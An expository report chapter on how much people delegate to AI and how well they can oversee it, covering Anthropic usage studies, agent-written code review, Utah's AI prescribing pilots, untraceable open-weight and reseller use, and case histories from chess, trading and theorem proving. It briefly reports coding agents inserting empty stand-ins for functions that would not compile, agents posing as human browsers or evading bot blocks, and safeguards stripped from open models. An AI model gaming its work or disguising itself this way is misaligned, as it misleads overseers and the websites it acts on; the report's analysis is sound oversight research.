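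Severe risks were rare. The most common, that of a distorted picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development. In some conversations Claude wrote whole series of romantic messages and advised when to send them, and users appeared to send them unchanged. A few later expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

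These grades measure the potential for harm. As for actual harm, Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations and that their picture of reality had become distorted in 0.048%. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret a decision may never return to tell the chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risk rose over that period, especially from about June 2025. Newer models, a different mix of users or greater willingness to confide in AI could each explain the rise. Because the researchers examined each conversation separately, they couldn't tell whether people defer more as they gain experience. Users rated the riskier conversations more favourably than average, so a developer that trained on such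 ratings could reward its models for taking over people's judgements.

All these usage studies come from Anthropic or include its staff, and they cover only its products. People who use another company's chatbot may delegate quite differently. Anthropic chose what to measure and publish, and outsiders can't inspect the conversations. Some of the findings are unflattering, which makes it less likely that the company published only good news. Sharma and colleagues also released their grading instructions, so other developers could run the same analysis.

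### Agents that act on a person's behalf

Personal agents may bring this kind of delegation into daily life. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and can do so without waiting for an instruction. In December 2026 OpenAI opened them to $20-a-month subscribers, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's competing agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to the broadcaster CNA.

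The number of accounts doesn't show how many decisions the agents make, since someone might use an agent only to compare train times. To measure delegation, a company would have to report how many purchases and messages its agents start by themselves, and how often users change or cancel them. An agent that reorders a brand of coffee is carrying out a task, but one that chooses a birthday present for a user's friend and writes the card without being asked is also deciding what the friendship calls for.

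### More code than anyone can read

Even a careful supervisor can't read everything that a large team of agents produces. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs and is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he had Claude translate Bun's roughly 535,000 lines of Zig into Rust, another programming language. The job took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner, whose company Anthropic had bought, was the only engineer supervising them.

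That comes to about 48,600 lines a day. Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), which includes a large study of reviews at the technology company Cisco, recommends reading no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour. Even at 500 lines an hour, one day's share would take 97 hours to read, and all of it would take about 27 working weeks of 40 hours. The new version was longer than the old one, with just over a million added lines, so a full review would have taken roughly twice as long.

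Sumner mainly supervised the process. He read the translation rules, watched the agents' output for problems, and compared much of the new code with the old. For each piece of code, two more copies of Claude looked for reasons it was wrong. When some agents put empty stand-ins in place of functions that wouldn't compile, he changed their instructions.

Automated tests did much of the remaining checking. Bun's existing tests worked with either version, and on one operating system they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on all six platforms, and he made sure none had been skipped.

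The tests still missed at least 19 new faults, all of which the team has since fixed. In one case, a line looked the same in both languages, but Rust dropped part of it from the release build, so the program failed there even though the test build worked. The project seems to have gone well, since the new version also fixes 128 older bugs. But the tests could do so much because the old program already defined the right behaviour, and a team that asks agents to design something new has no such standard to test against.

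*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed to fairly popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and only about 16% had a review that involved a person. Someone may still have read the code before submitting it, or reviewed it elsewhere.

In projects that received changes from both AI agents and human programmers, people reviewed the agents' changes nearly as often as the programmers' (about 30% compared with 31%). But 26% of the comments people wrote on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared with less than 2% on programmers' changes.

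Review has also become more common. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 34% of projects with changes from agents accepted all of them without review in May 2025, but only 13% did so in February 2026. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 code review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by humans. So people sometimes add oversight as AI does more, when they see a need for it.

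### Oversight that ends on a schedule

Utah has set out in advance how doctors will withdraw from some prescribing decisions. In October 2026 it approved a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments, but only those applied to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review.

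| Stage | What the physician does | What the physician can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription before it takes effect | Any mistake she notices |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews every decision afterwards | A repeat of the mistake, or further harm from it |
| After the 500th patient | Checks a weekly sample | Mistakes of a kind that turns up in the sample |

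The physician's role changes most after the hundredth patient, when she can no longer stop a prescription before the patient gets it. If she finds no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 cases without an error, the upper limit is about 0.6%, or 60 patients in 10,000. That limit may be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes do little lasting harm, but it would be a poor basis for letting AI prescribe riskier drugs.

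Utah already had similar schedules for systems that renew existing prescriptions. The company Doctronic began renewing drugs for conditions such as diabetes in January 2026. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore. The Utah Department of Commerce requires another company, Legion, to meet an accuracy standard as well. Physicians must agree with Legion's system in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most 4 and then 9 disagreements. Automation bias could inflate these rates if physicians see the system's answer before forming their own.

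Many safety researchers support this general approach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. Restoring those requirements later is difficult. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, but if a physician costs $120 an hour and needs three minutes for each case, her time alone costs $6. A company that set its price on the basis of reviewing only a sample of cases could hardly return to full review without charging more.

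Utah's Medical Licensing Board tried to reverse one of these decisions in April 2026. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, it strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). The Utah Department of Commerce answered the board's concerns the next day in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), and six months later the state approved Nolla's pilot. People still made that choice and the state can change it, but the physicians on the board could only advise.

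### Human approval in benefits, hiring and credit

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan let a computer program called MiDAS, much simpler than today's AI, accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud. In 2017 the state reported that 85% of the roughly 40,000 accusations the program had made alone were wrong. Among some 22,600 cases in which a person had taken some part, 44% were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but human involvement didn't guarantee a sound decision.

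Laws often treat a decision differently depending on whether a person or a machine made it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender might try to avoid this rule by having an employee confirm each refusal. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court considered what determined the outcome, not only who signed the refusal, and ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

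New York City's law on hiring software requires employers to publish bias audits of tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, but it lets employers decide for themselves whether a tool has that much influence. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Outsiders can't tell whether the rest didn't use such tools, broke the law, or concluded that their recruiters still made the real decision.

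### Human approval in war

The best-known account of AI in military targeting comes from journalism, because armies publish little about it. Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for his article on a system called Lavender. They told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

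That check could catch an error only if the system had picked a woman. If the account is accurate, a person approved each target but had almost no way to notice a wrong one. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants, described the system as a database for comparing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

US policy on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each strike. The Defense Department's directive, as revised in 2023, calls for systems that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to deploy a weapon, and delegate the choice of individual targets to the machine within those limits. Her control would depend on how well she could predict what the weapon would do there.

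The United States and China discussed the issue when their presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. China said, in an account quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither government said whether giving an officer 20 seconds for each target would meet that standard.

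## Evidence on AI use that cannot be counted or traced

Anthropic could count how often people interrupted Claude because every request passed through its own service. A developer that runs such a service can see each request, the account that sent it, and the answer. It can also close the account or change the model for everyone at once. Much other AI use leaves a less complete record, and some leaves no record at all.

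### How use escapes view

Suppose a mortgage broker lets an AI system choose which clients to put forward to lenders. How much anyone else could find out about this depends on how he accesses the AI.

| How the broker uses AI | What others could still see |
|---|---|
| He uses the developer's own service | The developer can see every request and answer, and which account sent them |
| He downloads an open-weight model and runs it on his own computer | The download site may keep a record of the download, but nobody else sees what he does with the model |
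| He buys access from a reseller | The developer sees the reseller's account, with many customers' requests mixed together, and the reseller can see the broker's |
| He uses office software that calls another company's model | The software company knows its customer, while the model's developer sees text without knowing whose decision it affects |
| His assistant uses a private chatbot account without telling him | The chatbot's developer can see the requests, but the broker sees only the finished list |
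| An agent logs in to lenders' websites with his password | The agent's developer may see its actions, while the lenders see what looks like the broker at work |

In none of these cases does a client he leaves out learn that a machine was involved, unless somebody tells her.

A private copy of a model leaves the fewest traces. The broker can run it on a computer disconnected from the internet, retrain it on data from his past clients, rename it and pass it on. In a November 2026 report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and another House committee point out that each renamed copy keeps the original's training and behaviour without disclosing its origin, and that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power is enough to strip the safeguards from one of the most capable of these models (House Homeland Security Committee,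 2026).

Even the customers of a popular product may not know which AI model it uses. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built Composer 2 on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

When people use AI through a reseller, the developer can't see who the customer is, and the customer sometimes can't tell which model they are using. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services that resell access to leading models without documenting its source, often to people in countries the developers don't serve. They checked 92 research projects from papers at two AI conferences in 2024. All 92 had published code that called a language model over the internet, and 21 used at least one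 reseller. They then searched other code for the same web addresses and found 17 resellers, which appeared in 187 academic papers. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17.

Zhang and colleagues then tested 24 services from three popular resellers, each sold as a particular model, by comparing their answers with the patterns typical of that model, and eleven failed. On a medical exam, one Google model got about 84% of questions right through Google's own service but about 37% through the resellers. A failed check doesn't prove that a reseller swapped the model, and the other 14 resellers may be better or worse. But the customers were researchers, and many of them published results about a model they may never have used.

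When one service calls another, each company may keep good records, but nobody sees the whole decision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses set up their own agents on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee everything its customers will use the agents for, and the customers can't inspect how the model behaves. If such an agent dropped a client from a list, the business would know its own settings, HubSpot might know which steps ran, and OpenAI might know what text went in and out. To reconstruct the decision, someone would have to obtain and match all three sets of records.

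Staff can unintentionally leave gaps in their employer's records of AI use. When an employee pastes a client's details into a chatbot on her own phone, the chatbot's developer has a record but her employer does not. If the client complains, the employer may search its systems and honestly report that no AI was used.

Agents that act through a person's account can mislead the websites they use, a problem that will grow if personal agents become common. Of the 30 leading agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Browsers normally send each website a short text identifying themselves. Seven agents used a stable text of their own and published the internet addresses they worked from, so websites could recognise them. Six sent text resembling Chrome's. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because its agent,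 Comet, did not identify itself.

### Attempts to count

The AI Agent Index counts agent products but not how many copies of each are in use. Staufer and colleagues found 95 candidates and kept the 30 that met their criteria for autonomy, importance and public availability at the end of 2025. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each and found nothing public for 227 of the 1,350 entries. The gap was much wider on safety, where 135 of 240 entries had no public information. They asked every company for corrections, but only four gave substantive comments.

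They relied on documents and did not test the agents, so some of the missing features may exist. They also left out agents that companies build for internal use and agents that do only one kind of job. A public list with looser criteria has more than 600 products. Still, nearly all of the 30 agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so those three companies hold records of much of the best-known agents' activity, even if nobody else can see them.

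Internet scans can find models that appear on no list. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, used a search engine for internet-connected machines to look for page titles and settings that identify 15 tools for running AI models. On 20 April 2025 they found 320,102 publicly accessible services, nearly half of them running Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. More than 210,000 had no valid domain name, so a regulator trying to trace one would often have only its numerical address.

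This total is too high in some ways and too low in others. It includes 24,531 programming notebooks and 4,526 pages made with a general web tool, and without them it falls to about 291,000. People also often run Ollama with a separate chat page, so one installation could count twice. But a scan misses any model on an ordinary laptop or behind a company's firewall, which is where a careful owner would keep it.

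The length of the scan also affects the count. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a report by a security company's research team, counts 175,000 machines running Ollama over 293 days, but 23,000 of them produced most of the activity. The company sells protection against such risks, so it has an interest in reporting a large number. Neither scan can show what people used the models for.

Companies can count their own AI use, but the result depends on what they measure. DoorDash told the House committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. That count would leave out a hundred families costing $4,900 each, or $490,000 in total. Tracking payments to the models' developers would show even less of this use, because DoorDash and Airbnb had paid them nothing. Airbnb said its AI ran overwhelmingly on American models, according to Outlook India's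 *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, yet IANS reports that Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Both statements can be true, because even a small share of a large company's AI use can include many conversations.

Download figures are easy to collect, but it is hard to tell from them how much a model is used. An automated testing system may download the same model hundreds of times, while a company may download it once and use it to serve a million customers. The research institute Stanford HAI describes the adoption of open models as "inherently hard" to measure.

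Companies that host open-weight models for others can measure use more directly. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day in August 2026. That was twice what OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, had open weights. These figures show that open-weight models are heavily used, but they leave out everyone who runs a model privately. A regulator could not use these counts to work out what share of mortgage applications an AI system had filtered before a lender saw them.

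### Misuse that is hard to attribute

Attackers benefit from the same gaps. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. The NCSC explained that attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These resellers sell access through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, much like the resellers in the academic study.

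The NCSC, writing about defence, considered the attacks easy to detect because they were so noisy. But detecting an attack is easier than finding out who is behind it. If an attacker uses a developer's own service, the developer may be able to match the attack to an account and a payment. With resold access, those records may identify only the reseller, and with a private copy there is no developer to ask. The software used is also little help in identifying the attacker. According to the FBI, both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex, the hacking tool that had drawn the most attention.

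The House chairs describe a similar case in South Korea, where someone broke into several of the largest banks and other financial institutions in September and October. The attacker reportedly used an open-source Chinese tool with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone in the world could have downloaded both. These attacks still leave investigators their usual clues, such as rented servers and stolen money. But the AI developer, which might have been the best witness, did not see how its model was used.

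### What withdrawal would take

A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it from every customer at once. In July 2026, members of the US House introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. An order under such a law could work well against a hosted model. If the developer had already released the weights, it could stop offering the download, but it could not switch off the copies people had already made.

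The House chairs compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs warn that removing entrenched Chinese models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026).

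The evidence on individual companies points to a shorter time. The chairs themselves write that replacing a model's derivatives can take months. DoorDash estimated six months for one model that was part of a larger system, but said it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately. So a company that knows which models it runs can probably replace them in months. Removing such models from a whole economy could still take years, because many companies would first have to discover that they had one. Anysphere's customers, for instance, couldn't have known that they needed to replace anything.

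Contracts give developers little additional control. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) notes that some licences for open-weight models restrict how people may use them, and that Google's terms for its early Gemma models allowed it to restrict use remotely. Courts have not tested many of these conditions, and requirements to display the original model's name have largely failed. Developers also can't enforce a licence against users they can't find.

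Open-weight models also soon match closed models, which their developers could still withdraw. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each major open-weight model's score on a combined index of AI ability. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

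The gap has not clearly narrowed, since Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024. Raschka notes that developers may also have reached these scores earlier with private models. A similar overall score doesn't guarantee similar skill at any one dangerous task. But according to the House chairs, an American developer found in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release.

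If this pattern continues, a developer that withholds a dangerous ability gives the world some months to prepare, for example by repairing software before attackers get an equally good model. After that, anyone could have the ability, and no one could withdraw it.

### Ways to make use traceable

Agents could identify themselves to the websites they visit by signing their requests, but of the 30 agents in the index, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent did so. It attaches a signature that only OpenAI's secret key could have produced, and any website can check it with the matching public key that OpenAI publishes. The signature proves that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not who asked for it or whether a person approved it.

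Signing works only for agents whose developers want websites to recognise them. If websites block agents or charge them more, developers have a reason to make their agents look like people. Browser Use, one of the products in the index, advertises that its agent gets past systems for blocking bots. A website could turn away every visitor without a signature, but people would then need a way to prove that they are human, and they could lose their anonymity by doing so.

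Registers would help buyers more than they would help police. The House chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. Cursor's customers would have learned about the Chinese model from such a list, and it would help a company that wanted to remove a model. But suppliers can list only what they know, and a dishonest supplier can rename a model and leave out its origin. A register of systems also doesn't show which decisions each system made.

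Logs can show individual decisions. When a request passes through several companies' services, each company could label its part with the same reference number so that an investigator could put the parts together. But the owner of a private model can turn logging off, and detailed logs would also record people's medical questions and business secrets.

Incident reports depend on somebody noticing that AI was involved. They also record failures but not the total number of uses. Fifty reports would mean one failure per 20,000 uses if people had used a system a million times, but one per 2 million if they had used it 100 million times. For open-weight models, nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth.

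Governments might find it easier to track chips, because the largest models need thousands of them and few companies make them. A server at a known location could check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This would help detect smuggling, but it wouldn't show what the chip is computing.

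A developer can also rent chips in another country's data centre without importing them, so a government might want to control access to chips as well as their location. It could, for example, require a licence for any data centre that supplied a lot of computing power to certain foreign companies. Operators would then have a strong reason to find out who their customers were. Such a rule might slow the training of new models, but it would not affect the copies that DoorDash or an attacker had already downloaded.

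Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that could run on a single server scored ten points below the leader on a widely used index, and the best that could run on a single chip scored 23 below. The broker could therefore run a useful model on a machine too ordinary for any government to track.

### Whether people should be able to run AI unobserved

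The features that frustrate investigators also protect ordinary users. A company that hosts a model can read what its customers ask, raise the price, or cut them off. Someone who runs her own copy can ask about an illness or a corrupt employer without telling anyone. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, gives the example of farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal. Nobody can monitor that use as it happens, and there seems to be little reason to.

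Open weights also limit the power of the leading developers, which matters because a small group with sole access to the best AI could seize control. Lambert, who builds open models himself, asks how people could trust one group to govern such a technology, and how existing institutions could survive if a few people controlled it. A country or company with its own copy of the weights would still have a working model if a developer cut it off, and researchers who have the weights can look for hidden loyalties. The House chairs seem to accept part of this argument, since they want American developers to release competitive open-weight models.

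However, releasing the weights removes any means of recall. If a model turns out to help people make weapons or to have a hidden flaw, the developer can only publish a warning. Private use also weakens the political remedies for gradual disempowerment. A law requiring human review of loan refusals would have little effect on a broker whose model nobody knew about. Open weights may keep people from becoming spectators of a few companies, while making it harder for them to see and correct what other people's AI systems are doing.

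Organisations can use open-weight models without using them in secret, which removes part of this conflict. A bank can download a model, run it on its own servers and still log every decision for a regulator. Privacy is a good reason not to monitor someone who asks a model about her own life, but a much weaker one when an organisation uses a model to make decisions about other people, who have an interest in knowing how those decisions were made. Lawmakers could therefore require organisations to keep records of lending or hiring decisions, whichever model they used, and leave private questions unmonitored. This would still miss organisations that broke the rule, but if a rejected applicant complained, an inspector could at least ask for the records.

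That approach doesn't help with a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands. The only reliable time to act on such a model is before release, and China may be moving towards doing so. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that the government is leaning towards releasing basic models freely, reviewing the most advanced for security, and limiting the most sensitive to domestic use. Reviewers would have to find a dangerous ability during testing, because a mistaken approval could not be reversed.

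## Case histories of chess, trading and mathematics

Machines have overtaken people at chess, at fast trading and, during 2026, at proving theorems. People have kept different amounts of control in each field.

### When a human partner stopped helping

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. *The Legibility Problem* (Carter, 2026) points out that the gap was still narrow, since Kasparov had won the first game.

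For some years afterwards, a person and a computer could play better together than either could alone. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers. Kasparov later credited their skill in choosing which positions the computers should examine more deeply. Chess players called such teams centaurs. The teams worked because people and machines made different mistakes. The engines of the time calculated far better than any person, but a good player could sometimes see that a plan would eventually fail when the engine had not searched far enough ahead to find the problem.

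Carter dates the end of this period to 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in under four hours by playing against itself. After that, he writes, a human partner added nothing. He is probably right, but the date is less certain than he suggests. In its first published match against Stockfish, a leading engine, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, which shows only that one engine was better than another. A proper test would have the same engine play many games with and without a human partner, and Carter cites none. Correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days for each move, offers indirect evidence. Nearly all games between its top players now end in draws, which suggests that people add little, though the draws could also mean that both sides are playing close to perfectly.

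Ratings help explain why the human partner became useless. Under chess's Elo system, a player rated d points below an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) of the points. The best human players are rated about 2,850, and the best engines about 3,600 on computer lists, which are only roughly comparable with human ratings. The 750-point gap gives the human an expected score of about 1.3%. So when the two disagree about a move, the engine is nearly always right. A partner who can't recognise the exceptions does best by playing whatever the engine suggests, just as the reviewer of benefit claims could most easily raise her accuracy by approving everything.

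### What chess and Go players do now

People still play chess against each other, and audiences still watch. Federations ban engines from human tournaments and lose little by it, because spectators want to see people play. An insurer that insists on human decisions can lose customers to a cheaper rival, but a chess tournament doesn't face that pressure. The ban is hard to enforce because a phone running an engine can outplay the world champion, so organisers search players for hidden devices and compare their moves with an engine's.

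Players also learn from engines. Carter writes that today's top grandmasters are stronger than any earlier generation, even though they can't fully understand how the best engines play. Something similar happened in Go after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his time, by 4 to 1 in 2016. Lee retired three years later, saying that nobody could defeat AI. But Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021 and found that play had improved after such programs appeared, partly because people tried new moves.

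Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach chess players concepts taken directly from AlphaZero. They searched its activations for concepts that explained why it chose one line of play over another. They kept the concepts that another version of the program could learn from examples and that did not appear in human games. Then they showed four top grandmasters positions illustrating these concepts, with AlphaZero's moves. All four became better at solving such positions. The sample is tiny, and someone who solves selected puzzles better may not win more games, but the result is evidence that people can learn some new concepts from a superhuman system.

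People have also found that a superhuman player can have a simple weakness. Researchers trained a program to find faults in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it learned to win by slowly surrounding a group of stones that KataGo failed to defend. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and in 2023, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo system. The fault hadn't shown up in KataGo's many earlier wins because ordinary opponents didn't play that way.

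### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

In trading, unlike in chess, machines may act before anyone knows there is a decision to make. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points and then quickly recovered, ending the day down 348 points, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the afternoon of 6 May 2010. They released their final findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. The trouble began in E-Mini futures, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index.

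| Time (New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A fund company starts selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aims to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price |
| 2:41 | High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and resell within seconds, start selling the contracts they have just bought. The price falls about 3% in four minutes |
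| 2:45:13 | These firms trade more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, largely with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stops E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and begins to rise |
| About 2:45 to 3:00 | Many firms' systems pause or withdraw from trading individual shares. With few real offers left, some shares change hands for a cent and others for $100,000 |
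| 2:51 | The fund company's program finishes selling |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund company's program in effect treated trading volume as a sign of willing buyers. But the high-frequency firms were passing contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding buyers. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a program that aims to sell 9% of volume goes from selling 900 a minute to 4,500. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas earlier that year the company had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts using a method that took account of price and time. The crash is a small example of the problem with easily measured goals that Christiano described.

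Nobody could have stepped in during the worst 14 seconds. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button in response to a signal. In that quarter-second, the high-frequency firms traded about 480 contracts, worth some $26 million.

### Disputes about the cause

The regulators' staff emphasised the large sale, but the Chicago exchange replied that the sale made up less than 9% of trading while it was under way. Paul Zubulake, an analyst quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, said the main lesson was that high-frequency traders were not responsible and that nobody had manipulated the market. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues later concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by competing for the few remaining buyers.

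In 2015 American prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house near London, of contributing to the 2010 flash crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the next year, though some researchers doubt that his orders had much effect on the day of the crash. Regulators had unusually good records of every order, but prosecutors still took five years to charge him. People might never agree on what caused an accident in a field with poorer records.

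Automated trading remains dominant. High-frequency firms account for about half of US share trading by common recent estimates, down from about 60% in 2009. The figure depends on the definition of automated trading, because even fund managers who choose shares themselves usually leave the timing of their orders to software.

### How trading halts return control

The five-second stop was too short for people to confer, even by phone. It worked because it gave buyers' systems time to return. People controlled the outcome through a rule they had written beforehand, which a machine applied.

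Longer halts give people time to think. The exchanges already had a rule for stopping the whole market, but it required a 10% fall, and a fall of that size after 2:30 pm would not have triggered a halt. In June 2010, WatersTechnology reports, the SEC and the brokerage industry's regulator began testing halts for single shares. At first, trading in a large company's share stopped for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Today, trading across the whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% and again if it falls 13%, except late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading until the next day. The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020.

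Trading halts can also cause confusion. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 halts in individual shares and funds made it harder to price funds that held the halted shares. Halts also don't protect a firm from its own software. In 2012 a faulty program at the brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes while staff tried to work out what was wrong.

The exchanges could repair much of the damage from the 2010 crash because they ran the marketplace. On the evening of the crash, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below pre-crash levels.

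### What a machine check of a proof establishes

In mathematics, AI overtook people at translating known proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, in about a year. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that in September 2025, people still had to help whenever an AI got stuck on such a translation. A year later, Anthropic's AI translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines in all, in 11 days. People had needed about 20 work-years to translate a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres.

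On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that it gives the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value. Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper. *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (DeepTech, 2026) reports that a month earlier Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had expected people and AI to solve the problem together in about 2050.

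The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. They had established four things:

1. The Lean statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had examined it carefully in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared them.
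4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs by different people accepted every step.

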